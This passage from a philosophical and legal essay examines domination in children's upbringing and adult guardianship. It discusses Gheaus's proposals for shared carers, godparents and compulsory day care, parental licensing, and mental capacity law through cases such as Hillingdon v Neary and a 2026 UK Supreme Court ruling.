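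American parents have less protection. The Supreme Court held in *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981) that a poor parent has no automatic constitutional right to a free lawyer, even when the state wants to end her parental rights permanently, though many states provide one. Foster families have even less protection. *Political Parenthood* recounts the case of Madeline Smith, a foster mother in New York who had looked after Eric and Danielle Gandy for four years. Both children regarded her as their mother, and Danielle had never seen her biological mother. The agency moved them because a social worker worried about Smith's arthritis. The Supreme Court decided in 1977 that an informal conference before the removal was enough protection. It reasoned that the state had created the foster family, whereas other families exist independently of the state.

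*Political Parenthood* rejects this contrast, arguing that the community decides who has authority over a child in every family. Even if that argument fails, the decision got the children's position backwards, because there is more reason to check the state's power over a child when the state has made itself her guardian. The children's interest in staying with the only mother they remembered did not depend on how the arrangement began.

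The state also needs checking when its officials do too little. Joshua DeShaney's father beat him repeatedly in Wisconsin in the early 1980s, and a caseworker who visited every month noted his injuries but did not remove him. When Joshua was four, his father beat him again, causing permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the county had not violated his constitutional rights, because the Constitution does not generally oblige a state to protect people from each other. A child whom the state wrongly leaves with an abusive parent therefore has no constitutional claim to match the one American parents have when the state wrongly takes their child.

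The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against governments both for failing to protect children and for interfering too far in families. In *Z and Others v. United Kingdom* (2001), it held the British government responsible because a local authority had left four children in appalling neglect for more than four years. In *Strand Lobben v. Norway* (2019), it found that Norway had violated a mother's and son's right to family life by letting his foster parents adopt him. These judgments came years after the events, too late to restore the children's early childhoods, but they give other officials a reason to take care.

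Public inquiries have played a similar role in England. In 1984, four-year-old Jasmine Beckford was killed by her stepfather after social workers had returned her to the family. An inquiry blamed the social workers for trusting the parents too much. In 1987, two doctors in Cleveland, in the north-east, diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children within a few months, and the authorities removed many of them. Most later went home. Parents, a local member of Parliament and the press forced an inquiry, which reminded officials that "the child is a person and not an object of concern". The Children Act 1989 then shortened the time limits on emergency removals and let parents challenge the removals.

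So the regress can stop in practice, but a circle fails if its members all rely on the same information. A judge who sees only the social worker's file is a weak check on the social worker, which is why the child's independent guardian matters. A circle also fails if nobody in it has a reason to act for the child. Parents have lawyers and can speak to newspapers, and officials have careers to protect, so either may push the others to act against the child's interests. Article 12 helps an older child, who can ring a helpline or tell a judge what she wants. A baby can do neither, and babies under one had the highest rate of confirmed maltreatment in 2023, at 21 per 1,000. Babies have no teacher to notice a bruise, and their parents mostly control whether anyone outside the household sees them regularly, since they can cancel the nurse's visit and stop inviting the grandmother.

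## Dividing power over children among several carers

Caseworkers and judges can act only on what somebody notices, and parents largely decide who sees a small child. Inspectors sent into more homes would see families on their best behaviour and then leave. Gheaus instead proposes that every child have several carers whom her parents could not send away at will. Gheaus does not expect this to end domination in the family, and she thinks trying to end it would be a mistake.

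### Why some domination remains

Parents remain responsible for a small child even when they leave her with a babysitter, and they choose the babysitter. Their decisions about their own lives also determine much of hers. A mother who takes a night shift, for example, also decides who will put her son to bed. Gheaus thinks that parents could not weigh a child's interests in every such decision, and that nobody could hold them to account for every lapse.

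Outsiders would often miss the interference that matters most. Gheaus points out that many important events between parents and children are purely psychological. If a father turns cold towards his son for an afternoon because the boy lost a football match, a visitor in the same room might not notice.

Her main reason is still that constant monitoring would destroy the intimacy children need. In *Republican Families?* she adds a bolder claim, that being close to someone partly consists in being vulnerable to them. A girl would not be close to her mother if nothing her mother said could hurt her. If this is right, a monitor that reliably prevented such hurts would destroy some of the family's closeness even if nobody in the family noticed it.

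These claims justify less parental power than they may seem to. Constant observation makes people behave unnaturally, but a weekly swimming lesson or a yearly visit to the doctor does not stop a family from being close. The vulnerability that intimacy requires is emotional, so a mother can be close to her daughter without having the power to deny her a vaccine.

How much domination is acceptable also depends on how strict the demand for non-domination is. If nobody may ever dominate anyone, whatever the benefit, adults would have to bring up children without intimacy, which Gheaus finds hard to accept. She treats non-domination as one good among several, and concludes that children have an interest in being raised by people who hold some dominating power over them, but no interest in their using it. On this view, the aim is to reduce domination as far as adequate care allows.

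Gheaus would give up some of children's well-being, as long as they still receive adequate care, to make them less subject to domination. Parents may object to this. If a girl would be slightly happier in a family with fewer checks, and her parents would never in fact mistreat her, it is hard to say what she gains from the checks. The republican answer has to be that she gains security, because her happiness would no longer depend on her parents staying as they are.

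### Whether vulnerability is a flaw

Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, in *Against Reviving Republicanism* (2006), reject the idea that vulnerability in close relationships is a flaw. They argue that anyone who marries or makes a friend gives another person the means to hurt them, and that a life arranged to avoid this would be a poor one.

Gheaus agrees with much of this. She doubts that anyone should want to eradicate domination from loving relationships, even between adults, and admits that republicans must then explain when non-domination is desirable. But an adult can leave a friend who turns cruel, whereas a child neither chose her parents nor can leave them. So although friends do each other no wrong by being close, parents' power over a child may still be regrettable.

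The power to hurt someone's feelings is different from the legal power to run their life. Husbands in Victorian England had both. They lost a good deal of legal power when wives gained the right to own property, and few people now think that marriage became less intimate as a result. Brennan and Lomasky defend the emotional vulnerability between parents and children well, but their point does not show that a father needs the power to stop his son from seeing an aunt.

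In *Pettit's Civic Republicanism and Male Domination* (2008), Marilyn Friedman defends her narrower definition of domination, on which people who have power but don't abuse it do not dominate. According to Almeida and Elias (2014), in *O conceito de liberdade como não dominação sob a perspectiva feminista*, one of her reasons is that nobody should be punished merely for being able to dominate. Even if men as a group are in a position to dominate women, an individual man who has done nothing does not deserve to be punished for it.

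This is a fair point about punishment, but limiting a power need not punish anyone. A charity that starts requiring two signatures on its cheques is not accusing its treasurer of theft. Similarly, a law that protected a girl's visits to her grandmother would not accuse her parents of anything. Almeida and Elias defend Pettit in a related way. They treat non-domination as a standard for regulating political life and emphasise people's ability to contest what others do to them.

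Friedman's other reason is harder to answer. She argues, in a passage that Gheaus quotes, that a carer's capacity to help must be "diverse and adaptable enough" to deal with situations nobody foresaw. When a toddler has a seizure in a supermarket, the adult with him has to act at once and without permission. Gheaus replies that the need for such flexibility does not rule out holding parents publicly accountable for arbitrary interference. A surgeon who improvises in an emergency can still explain herself afterwards. But Friedman's argument does affect the choice of remedy. If carers need broad and flexible powers, taking them away from parents could leave the child worse off, and it may be safer to let parents keep them and give some to other people as well.

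### The monopoly of care

The political philosopher Robert Goodin set out in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) when it is objectionable for one person to depend on another. He was mainly worried about exploitation, and he thought the risk of abuse becomes unacceptable when a relationship combines these features:

1. One side has much more power than the other.
2. The weaker side vitally needs something that the stronger side provides.
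3. The stronger side has discretion over whether and how to provide it.
4. The weaker side cannot get it from anyone else.

In *Children's Vulnerability and Legitimate Authority Over Children*, Gheaus argues that any good upbringing involves need and unequal power, because children need care and a child as powerful as her parents could refuse her medicine. It also involves discretion, since the alternative is to have robots raise children by rule. But good care doesn't require parents to be its only source. Parents have that monopoly because the law lets them exclude other adults from the child's life, so Gheaus would end this right except where using it serves the child.

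Most children have two parents, but this may not prevent a monopoly of power over them. Gheaus notes that many children live with one parent, and that in other families one parent does nearly all the hands-on care. Parents who live together also tend to share interests, and each may cover for the other's failings. Nor can a child leave one parent's care for the other's while both live in the same house.

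Schools and doctors do not end parents' monopoly either. Véronique Munoz-Dardé argued in 1999 that children are best protected when family and state restrict each other's power. Gheaus answers that power over a child must come from several separate sources. The sources aren't separate as long as parents can change schools to get away from a teacher who asks awkward questions.

Suppose a nine-year-old's father has started to drink. He has not hit her, and no court would remove her. If he is the only adult she can rely on, she has to put up with it or run away. If she already spends every Friday night with her godmother, she can ask to stay until Monday. Gheaus calls this a temporary exit, and it gives the girl some protection long before anybody would call a hotline. Her father also knows that the godmother will notice if he neglects her, so he is less able to do so with impunity. A baby cannot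 ask to stay elsewhere, so a second carer protects a baby mainly by noticing neglect.

A conscientious parent cannot, acting alone, divide power over a child among several carers. Gheaus remarks in *Having slaves and raising children*, on Justice Everywhere, that handing the child over to the state would hardly do the child a favour. Parents can invite an aunt to share in the care, but they can also withdraw the invitation. Inviting her reduces their power a little, because she and the child would protest if they withdrew the invitation. Only a change in the law could remove their power to do so.

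### Protected friendships, godparents and day care

Gheaus describes a modest reform and two more ambitious ones. The modest reform would protect a child's relationships with adults who are fit to care for her. A school-age child could choose to spend Sunday morning at a museum with her teacher, or at church with a neighbour, even if her parents wanted her to play sports with them. A teenager who had fallen out badly with his parents could stay with a family friend. The state would vet the adults and decide which choices children may make at which ages.

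Under Gheaus's secular godparent scheme, each child would have at least one adult who lives outside her home and takes on a duty to care for her. Godparents would not have custody, but they would have a right to spend time with the child. Gheaus leaves open how they should be chosen.

The most demanding reform is compulsory day care, which Gheaus would require for all children over the age of one. They would spend part of the week at a good centre with enough trained staff who stay in their jobs. Schools would employ social workers whom children could go to in an emergency. She also prefers institutions because they can protect the free time children need to play, draw and ask odd questions. Parents who agree that children need this time may still sign their own up for extra lessons because everyone else's children have them. A day-care centre that gives all its children time to play relieves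 parents of some of that pressure.

| Reform | What parents could no longer do | Who could still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting existing relationships | End them without showing that this serves the child | A child whose parents never let her form any |
| A godparent for every child | Refuse to let the godparent see her | A child whose godparent loses interest |
| Compulsory part-time day care from age one | Keep her at home all week | A baby under one |

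The gap in the last row is serious, because babies under one have the highest rate of confirmed maltreatment in the United States. Compulsory day care would begin just after the most dangerous year, so a godparent or a visiting nurse would have to cover that year.

Parents also need to be able to turn some people away. Gheaus accepts that nobody could settle a baby into a feeding routine if relatives could interfere at will. Older children need this protection too, since some adults seek out children to abuse them, and a suspicious parent is often the first to act. Gheaus would still let carers exclude an adult for the child's own sake, which raises the practical question of who must prove what, and how quickly. A workable rule would let a mother protect her child by stopping contact the same day, but require her to justify the decision to a court within a few weeks so that she could not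 use this power to punish a grandmother.

The argument that society already trusts most of these other adults with children of their own is weak. Gheaus also complains that society lets almost anybody raise the children they conceive, without any check, so being allowed to raise children is poor evidence that a particular neighbour is safe.

### Licensing parents instead

If power over a child must be justified by her interests, it might seem simpler to give it only to good parents. In *Licensing Parents* (1980), LaFollette argued that the state should require all parents to hold a licence, as it does with doctors and drivers. He accepted that any test would sometimes give the wrong result, but thought a moderately reliable one was enough to justify licensing. If the procedures were too faulty, he thought regulators should stop. In *Licensing Parents Revisited* (2010), he finds it odd that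 people who insist on licences for lawyers and pharmacists reject the idea outright for parents, when children are so vulnerable to the people meant to serve them.

Gheaus favours licensing in principle, since she gives no weight to an adult's wish to be a parent, but she doubts that anyone has a reliable test. Even a fairly good test would turn away many good parents, because serious mistreatment is uncommon. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 applicants would seriously mistreat a child, and that the test gives the right result for 80 percent of them and 80 percent of the others. The authorities would refuse 240 of the 300, but also 1,940 of the other 9,700. Almost nine in ten of those refused would have been acceptable parents, and 60 dangerous applicants would still get a licence.

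Good parents who lose the chance to raise a child lose something important, but Shields (2020) argues in *Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction* that a child's interest in not being abused matters more, even if many more adults lose out than children gain. He is more worried about how a state would enforce licensing. It could sterilise everyone reversibly until they passed a test, which would violate their bodies. It could take babies from unlicensed mothers at birth, which would give pregnant women a reason to avoid doctors. Or it could pay people to take the test, in which case poor people would take it for the money and risk a wrong result, while richer people could ignore it.

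Governments have also judged parents unfit on a large scale. Shields cites babies whom authorities took from unmarried mothers in Ireland and Britain, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children whom Australian agencies and missions put into institutions, and indigenous children whom Canada sent to residential schools. He expects that a licensing scheme today would also discriminate, and that there would be too few adoptive homes. Bracanovic (2018) adds that licensing would endanger the intimate relationships that LaFollette himself thinks people need in order to develop an impartial morality.

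Part of the principle behind licensing can be applied without testing everyone. When adults are already disputing custody, a court can decide by the child's interests alone. Gheaus mentions cases in which judges gave a child to a genetic father years after a successful adoption, because the father had been wrongly shut out before the birth. She would let any willing adult be considered for custody of a particular child. She expects courts would rarely move children under this rule, since breaking a stable attachment is seldom good for a child.

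Licensing also looks more reasonable for the extra carers than for parents. Gheaus says the authorities would only need to identify adults who are unlikely to harm children, and they would not be breaking up an existing family. A woman also loses much less if the state wrongly refuses her as a godmother than if it wrongly refuses her as a mother.

### What the research on other carers supports

Gheaus relies on research from 1996 to 2006 for the claims that good day care benefits children and that a single caring, dependable adult makes them more resilient. Later studies partly support both claims.

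The results for day care depend on the child's age and the quality of the care. Tarjei Havnes and Magne Mogstad (2011) studied Norway's expansion of subsidised places for children aged three to six in the 1970s. Children in areas that expanded quickly got more education and relied less on welfare as adults than trends in slower areas would have predicted. Quebec had worse results after it introduced child care at five dollars a day, starting in 1997, for all children below school age. Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan (2008) compared families there with families in the rest of Canada and found more aggression and illness among the children, and more hostile parenting. In 2019 they reported that the effects had lasted, with worse health and more crime among young people who had been eligible. A common explanation is that Quebec expanded quickly and much of the care was mediocre.

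The most relevant evidence on very young children comes from Bologna, where Margherita Fort, Andrea Ichino and Giulio Zanella (2020) used day-care admission cut-offs to compare similar children, some of whom got more day care before the age of three. Each extra month lowered their IQ at ages eight to fourteen by about half a percent, and the loss was greater in richer families. A plausible reason is that these children would have had more one-to-one attention at home.

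These losses do not refute Gheaus, whose argument requires only that day care be compatible with adequate care. A child from a prosperous Bolognese family who scores a few points lower has still had an adequate upbringing. The Quebec findings are a bigger problem for her, because children's behaviour and their relationships with their parents both suffered. The evidence supports high-quality part-time care from about the age of three, but gives much less support to making it compulsory from the age of one.

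One finding does favour compulsion. Thomas Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) studied German children who started child care at three, and found that those least likely to attend gained the most from it, apparently because they had less support at home. If so, voluntary places tend to miss the children who need them most. But the families in all of these studies had chosen the care, so the studies don't show how children fare when their parents resent having to send them.

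Research on having a dependable adult has a similar limit. Levi van Dam and colleagues (2018) combined studies of "natural mentors", such as relatives and teachers whom young people had found for themselves. The correlation with doing well was only about 0.1 for having a mentor and about 0.2 for having a good relationship with one. Some of the correlation may be because cheerful, sociable teenagers attract mentors more easily. Programmes that assign a mentor are closer to the godparent scheme. Elizabeth Raposa and colleagues (2019) combined seventy studies of such programmes and found an average benefit of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

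Duration also seems to matter. Jean Grossman and Jean Rhodes (2002) followed adolescents in Big Brothers Big Sisters, an American mentoring programme. Those whose mentors stayed for a year or more improved the most, while those whose mentors left within a few months lost some of their sense of self-worth. A godparent who gives up could therefore be worse for a child than no godparent. This supports Gheaus's insistence on continuity, but it makes a universal scheme harder to run.

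### The costs

More carers means more people who can disagree about a child. Gheaus replies that divorced parents already share the care of their children, though they are probably more prone to conflict than most, so society seems to think that some conflict is better for a child than losing a parent. But the child already loves a divorced father and has no such bond at first with a godmother whom the state assigned, so conflict over her may harm the child more than the relationship helps.

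The law also has limited means to protect a relationship from a hostile parent. In Gheaus's example, Ada and Bob separate after years in which Ada did the child care and Bob earned the money. A court can give Bob time with his children, but it can't control how Ada makes them feel about him. Gheaus contrasts this with depending on the only baker in town, which is harmless if the law requires the baker to serve you. A mother who dislikes a godfather could likewise obey every rule and still sigh whenever his name came up. The reform would therefore work best in families that more or less welcome it, though other families need it more.

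Parents would lose some freedom, including freedom to move. If a child has close and protected relationships near home, moving away harms her more than it does now, and Gheaus accepts that parents may have to lose the right to uproot her arbitrarily. Such a limit is reasonable for a father who moves his daughter every year because he is restless, but it would be harsh on a mother who moves because her rent has doubled, and dangerous for one escaping a violent partner. A milder rule could require parents to give a reason for moving and to keep up the child's important relationships through visits and calls. Parents would also gain, since other people would take over some of the work.

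Finding enough carers may be the hardest part. If every American child had a godparent and each godparent took two children, the country would need about 37 million godparents, or roughly one adult in seven. Gheaus compares this to finding homes for orphans, which everyone agrees a society must do, though she admits that the scale is different. She suggests using pay and other incentives. She also thinks more adults would come forward if parents could not end the relationship at will, because people hesitate to grow attached to a child they may lose. She responds to the worry that such rules would put people off having children by pointing out that bans on child labour may have done so too, and nobody thinks this undermines children's right not to work.

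Finally, the state would gain power, because officials would license the carers, run or inspect the day-care centres and rule on disputes about exclusion. Canada's residential schools, which the state also said would benefit children, show what can happen when parents cannot refuse. Part-time day care is very different, because the children come home every evening and can tell someone what happened. Letting parents choose between independent centres would still make it safer, even though some parents could then avoid a teacher who asks awkward questions.

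Gheaus argues that regular contact with several carers would protect children better and less intrusively than home visits by social workers. This holds as long as parents see the other carers as friends of the family. If the law obliged every godparent to report suspicions, some mothers would stop telling the godmother when they were struggling, as they now avoid telling the nurse. The godmother is useful as a check because she is close to the child, and she may lose that closeness if the family sees her as an inspector.

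## Adults under guardianship

Most people leave their parents' power at eighteen, but an adult can come under a guardian's authority at any age, for example after a stroke or the onset of dementia. Some people with severe learning disabilities pass from a parent's authority to a guardian's without ever having run their own lives. Nobody expects most of these wards to outgrow their guardians' power, so the developing-agent defence cannot justify that power.

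### How an adult becomes a ward

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers people aged sixteen and over who cannot make a particular decision. A woman may be unable to decide whether to sell her house and still be able to decide whom to see. The law presumes that she has capacity, and an unwise choice does not by itself disprove it. Before anyone decides for her, they must take all practicable steps to help her decide. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it, or communicate a decision.

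If an adult lacks capacity, whoever is looking after her often makes the decision. A care worker or relative may go ahead with an act of care without asking a court if they reasonably believe that she lacks capacity and that the act is in her best interests. Larger matters may fall to an attorney she chose while she still had capacity, or to a deputy appointed by the Court of Protection, and the court can also decide the matter itself. All of them must act in her best interests, which requires them to look for a less restrictive way of meeting her needs and to consider her wishes, feelings and values, though they do not have to do what she wants.

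American guardianship is a matter of state law and is usually broader. A relative, a hospital or a public official asks a court to declare someone incapacitated, and if the judge agrees, normally on clear and convincing evidence, the court appoints a guardian. The judge can limit the guardian's powers to certain matters or let the guardian decide nearly everything, including where the ward lives, what treatment she has and how she spends her money. Many states call the person in charge of money a conservator, and California uses that word for adults' guardians generally. Many states tell guardians to decide as the ward would have decided, and to use the best-interests standard only if they cannot work that out. The guardianship lasts until the ward dies or a court ends it, and the ward often has to ask the court to do so.

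### Who counts the wards

| Power | How many | Routine check |
|---|---|---|
| Carers acting without an appointment, England and Wales | Nobody counts | None specific to the power |
| Deputies, England and Wales | Roughly 60,000 | Reports to the Office of the Public Guardian |
| Confinement in hospitals and care homes, England | 332,455 applications in the year to March 2024 | Fresh assessment at least once a year |
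| Guardians and conservators, United States | Perhaps 1.3 million | Usually a yearly report to the court |

The American figure is an old estimate. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, used it in *Beyond Guardianship* (2018), along with an estimate that guardians and conservators controlled $50 billion. Many states could not report how many cases were open, so there is no reliable national total. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded in 2016 that no one knew how often guardians abuse their wards. There is also no national count of wards who regain their rights.

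A yearly report helps only if somebody reads it and checks it against how the ward is living. When Naomi Karp and Erica Wood surveyed American court staff and other specialists for *Guardianship Monitoring* (2007), only a minority said that their court regularly sent anyone to visit wards. With a court's approval, a professional guardian in Las Vegas named April Parks took control of many elderly people, some of whom learned of it only when she arrived to move them out of their homes. She went to prison in 2019 for exploiting her wards, and Nevada now gives people facing guardianship a lawyer.

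In England, a hospital or care home that confines someone who lacks capacity must ask the local council for authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, and the council sends assessors. NHS England reported that councils completed 19 percent of standard applications within the legal limit of 21 days in 2023–24, and that the average application took 144 days. About 124,000 cases were still waiting at the end of the year. An authorisation lasts at most a year, and a judge reviews it only if somebody challenges it. Courts receive a few thousand applications a year about deprivation of liberty, so most confined people never have a judge consider their case.

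### Discretion, insecurity and servility

In *A Civic Republican Analysis of Mental Capacity Law*, the philosopher Tom O'Shea argues that mental capacity laws create arbitrary power even when the people who use them are kind and law-abiding. He describes a social worker who begins to doubt whether an elderly woman can decide where to live, but chooses not to pursue the doubt. The law permits an assessment but does not require one, so the woman stays at home only as long as the social worker chooses not to pursue it.

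If she suspects this, she has reason to fear a move and to keep the social worker happy. She may hide a fall or accept a helper she dislikes. O'Shea notes that the mere possibility of intervention perversely makes the woman more dependent on the social worker's will than certainty would, because being agreeable would gain her nothing if the move were certain.

The wording of the law gives assessors more discretion. In *Re E* (2012), an intelligent and articulate woman with anorexia refused tube feeding, and the court found she lacked the capacity to refuse. Psychiatrists and lawyers disagree about whether someone like her fails to "use or weigh" the facts or weighs them by values that other people find disturbing. An assessor who already thinks she should be fed can choose the reading that allows it. Even under clear rules, two careful assessors may judge the same person differently.

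Other officials also have discretion. Prosecutors, for example, decide whether a case is worth bringing. O'Shea accepts that rigid rules might produce worse results. But a prosecutor needs evidence of an offence before acting, whereas a capacity assessor can act on just a reasonable doubt about someone's mental capacity.

Much of a guardian's power lies in imposing decisions that are each too minor to contest in court but together shape a person's life. O'Shea calls this power "micro-domination" in *Disability and Domination*. He quotes Darby Penney, a former psychiatric patient, who found that the worst intrusions concerned when she ate, when she could use the telephone and whom she could see. A law that improved only how major decisions are made would not address her complaint.

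Some people will reply that nobody can dominate the choices of a person who cannot choose. Pettit limits his main theory to "able-minded" adults. O'Shea answers that a person can make a choice without making it competently. The woman in *Re E* had formed a settled intention to refuse food, so whoever overrode it interfered with her choice. He concedes that a few people, such as some patients in a coma, may make no choices. Their guardians can still damage their interests with impunity, which is enough to give them the kind of complaint that a baby has.

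### Testing by diagnosis or by function

Under the English test, if two people are equally unable to weigh a decision, but one is simply furious and the other has a mental disorder, only the second can lose the right to make it. O'Shea objects that this gives officials a power over people with psychological disabilities that they do not have over others who decide no better. People with these disabilities have to be more careful around carers and doctors, and the law marks them as having a lower standing even if nobody ever overrules them. O'Shea would drop the requirement of a diagnosis and test only whether the person can make the decision.

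This is a strong argument about equality, but the diagnosis requirement also protects people. Suppose a lonely widower of eighty wants to marry a woman his children distrust. To stop him, they now have to show that something is wrong with his mind or brain. Without that requirement, they would need to show only that he is not weighing the risks, and many people in love don't. Dropping only the diagnosis requirement would therefore widen the discretion that worries O'Shea.

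A functional test needs a further limit, such as the one in the 2017 guardianship act from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states. The act does not require a diagnosis, but a judge must find that the person cannot meet essential needs for health, safety or self-care because they cannot evaluate information or make decisions, even with support. Under this test, the widower would keep the right to decide as long as he can look after himself. Only a few states have adopted the act.

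### Steven Neary's year away from home

In *Hillingdon v Neary* (2011), a council kept a disabled man from his father's home while using the procedures meant to protect him. Steven Neary, who was 21 and had autism and a severe learning disability, lived with his father, Mark, in west London. At the end of December 2009, Mark was ill and exhausted and asked the council to look after Steven for a few days. According to Garden Court Chambers' *London Borough of Hillingdon v Neary* (2011), the council then kept Steven in a support unit against his father's wishes from 5 January to 23 December 2010.

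Steven could and did complain. He lacked the capacity to decide where to live, but he consistently said that he wanted to go home. On O'Shea's account, the council was overriding a choice.

The council's power had to serve Steven's best interests, and the council believed that it did. It had some reason to worry, since Steven's behaviour could be difficult and he had put on a lot of weight at home, probably because his father used food to manage him. But the judge, Mr Justice Peter Jackson, found that the council had never made a genuinely balanced assessment. According to *London Borough of Hillingdon v Neary* (2011), a note by specialist barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, the council's very full records for the year contained no attempt to weigh the loss of family life against the advantages of the unit. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The right to family life and liberty of persons affected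 by disability* recounts that the judge called the council's belief that it was acting for Steven's good "neither here nor there".

The council itself applied the limits that Parliament had set on its power. One part of the council ran the unit, another planned Steven's care, and senior social workers authorised his confinement. They gave no authorisation for about four months, and did so then only because Steven had wandered out and been involved in an incident with a member of the public. The first assessor approved the unit without considering in any detail whether he could return home. The judge said that using the safeguards to win a dispute about where someone should live turned the spirit of the Act "on its head".

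The limits failed for most of the year. The council was slow to appoint an independent advocate and never carried out an effective review. It told Mark that he could go to court if he disagreed. The judge said that the rights were Steven's, not his father's, and that when a relative does not go to court, this "does not relieve the local authority of the obligation to act, it redoubles it". The council eventually brought the case, and Steven was home two days before Christmas. Jackson ruled the following June that the council had breached Steven's rights to liberty, to family life and to a speedy review of his detention. He thought Steven would probably have gone home much earlier if the council had acted promptly.

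The council could also have managed with less power by supporting Steven at home. The judge held that the state must show that a person's family cannot meet his needs, even with help, before it keeps him elsewhere. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers noticed a tension between this rule and a policy of helping disabled adults to live independently, as other adults do. A presumption in favour of the family could trap a man of thirty who wants to leave his parents, but Steven wanted to live at home, which resolves the tension in his case. Mark had been a check on the council, but Steven would still depend on his father at home, so the council would remain useful as a check on Mark.

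The Small Places blog post *safeguards and secrets* (2011) found the outcome heartening despite the conflicts of interest built into the safeguards. But the outcome depended on a persistent father, and a resident without one might have stayed in the unit for years.

### The Supreme Court's new test

After the *Cheshire West* ruling of 2014, courts treated anyone who lacked capacity as deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, whether or not they minded. Seven judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled that decision on 2 June 2026. Decision-makers must now weigh the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, how staff impose them, and how closely the situation resembles confinement in a prison cell.

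Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that someone who lacks legal capacity can now give valid consent to being confined. They must be aware of their surroundings, have a basic understanding of their situation and show that they accept it. An objection will usually lead to a finding that they are deprived of their liberty, so the safeguards would still protect Steven Neary.

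A republican can welcome part of this ruling. People whom the law classes as unable to decide can now change their legal position by saying no, and a contented resident may escape an intrusive assessment. But a resident who is not deprived of liberty also loses the independent assessor and access to an advocate that the safeguards provide. The court understood why its predecessors wanted regular reviews for vulnerable people, but held that this did not justify stretching the definition of deprivation of liberty. That may well be right about the European Convention on Human Rights, whose article on liberty concerns confinement. Domination is different, because a slave who likes his master still has a master. A resident's contentment therefore cannot settle whether the people in charge of her have arbitrary power.

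Contentment is also hard to recognise, because a resident who has learned to please the staff may seem to have agreed. In *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care warns staff that compliance is not the same as consent, and tells them to look out for sedation, fear of the consequences and a wish not to be a burden. The last two are close to the insecurity and servility that O'Shea describes.

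One of the first rulings to apply the test shows that people like AR, who is 25 and has autism and severe learning disabilities, may lose out. Like Steven, he went into respite care that turned into a placement, and his parents wanted more time with him, including nights at home. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* reports that staff supervise him continuously, limit his outings and sometimes redirect him physically. Judge Burrows found that AR did not understand the arrangements well enough to consent to them, but held that he was not deprived of his liberty, because the restrictions protected him and helped him take part in ordinary life. The judge welcomed the council's offer to pay for an advocate for twelve months but did not order a further hearing, since anyone unhappy with the care plan could come back to court. Once the advocate's twelve months end, it will probably be up to his parents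 to do that.

Trial judges are still working out the new test. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) discusses another example, *TW v Worcestershire County Council*.

Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society fear that hundreds of thousands of disabled people could lose their safeguards, according to The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…for disabled people’*. The government also expects significantly fewer authorisations in the long run. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care homes, points out in its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* that staff must still act in residents' best interests. That duty protects residents less when no outsider visits them. But the old system was already failing the people in its backlog, and fewer cases may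 mean quicker visits for those who object. Parliament could give everyone under continuous supervision a yearly independent visit without calling their care detention. It passed a replacement for the safeguards in 2019, but no government has brought it into force.

### Wards who do not complain

Pettit relies heavily on people's ability to contest power after someone has used it, through tribunals, appeals boards and ombudsmen. O'Shea argues that this works badly for many disabled people, because they must first know that they can object, think that their view is worth hearing and be able to express it. Living under other people's decisions can weaken all three. Judi Chamberlin, another former patient whom he quotes, said that being labelled and treated confirmed her sense that she was worthless.

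Even rich and famous wards can fail to ask a court to end their guardianship. Britney Spears lived under a California conservatorship for more than thirteen years, during which she recorded albums and performed in Las Vegas. In June 2021 she told the judge that she had not known she could ask to end it. The court ended it that November.

O'Shea also objects to tribunals because experts who take up a ward's complaint act for her, so she gets no practice in acting for herself. He borrows the term "usurpation" for this, which the discussion of paternalism towards adults also used. A person who never handles her own disputes becomes worse at noticing them.

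O'Shea's suspicion of experts goes too far for some wards. A judge got Steven home, and a woman with advanced dementia will not free herself by political organising. O'Shea does not rule out tribunals, though he thinks they should not be the main republican remedy. In *Civic Republican Disability Justice*, he grants that prompt review after a carer acts can make the carer's power acceptable. But review is weak if it starts only when the ward complains. Courts can avoid this by setting the date of the next review in advance and sending someone who does not answer to the guardian. O'Shea also notes that oversight can do harm if support workers spend so long on reports that they have little time left to help.

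### Deciding in advance

O'Shea's first remedy is for people to set the terms of others' power over them while they still can. A man who has manic episodes could write down how to recognise one, when others should assess his capacity and what they should do. He might ask them to let him stay up all night painting, but to make him take his heart medicine even if he feels invincible and refuses it.

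When the man's sister later insists on the medicine, she interferes with him on his own instructions, just as Bob follows Andrea's instructions when he withholds the key to her alcohol cupboard. O'Shea thinks the republican view explains this case better than the view that freedom is simply the absence of interference. The rival view implies that either the plan makes the man less free or a forced dose somehow isn't interference. On the republican view, the sister's power is not arbitrary because he controls it.

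When a man refuses medicine that his earlier plan accepts, it is not obvious that the plan still carries his authority, and O'Shea admits that plans may not bind for ever. The problem is hardest in dementia. Suppose a retired professor writes that nobody should treat her infections once she can no longer read, and ten years later she cannot read but is cheerful and enjoys the garden. Her instructions make her carers' power less arbitrary from the point of view she held when she wrote them, but following them would let her die of an infection while she still enjoys her life. A plan is easier to defend if the illness comes and goes, because the person who wrote it will recover and can revise it.

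Plans also need legal force. In England a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors, who must consider most other wishes but need not follow them. In *W v M & Ors*, the family of a minimally conscious woman asked the Court of Protection in 2011 to let doctors withdraw artificial nutrition and hydration. She had told relatives that she would not want to depend on others but had left no formal refusal, and the judge decided that keeping her alive was in her best interests. O'Shea wants advance plans to have a firmer legal basis and notes that few people make them.

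Steven Neary, like many lifelong wards, could probably never have written one. O'Shea suggests giving such people control over the procedure instead. If a woman feels that a parent or care worker doesn't understand her, she might be able to exclude that person both from making the decision and from giving evidence about it.

### Disabled people as authors of the rules

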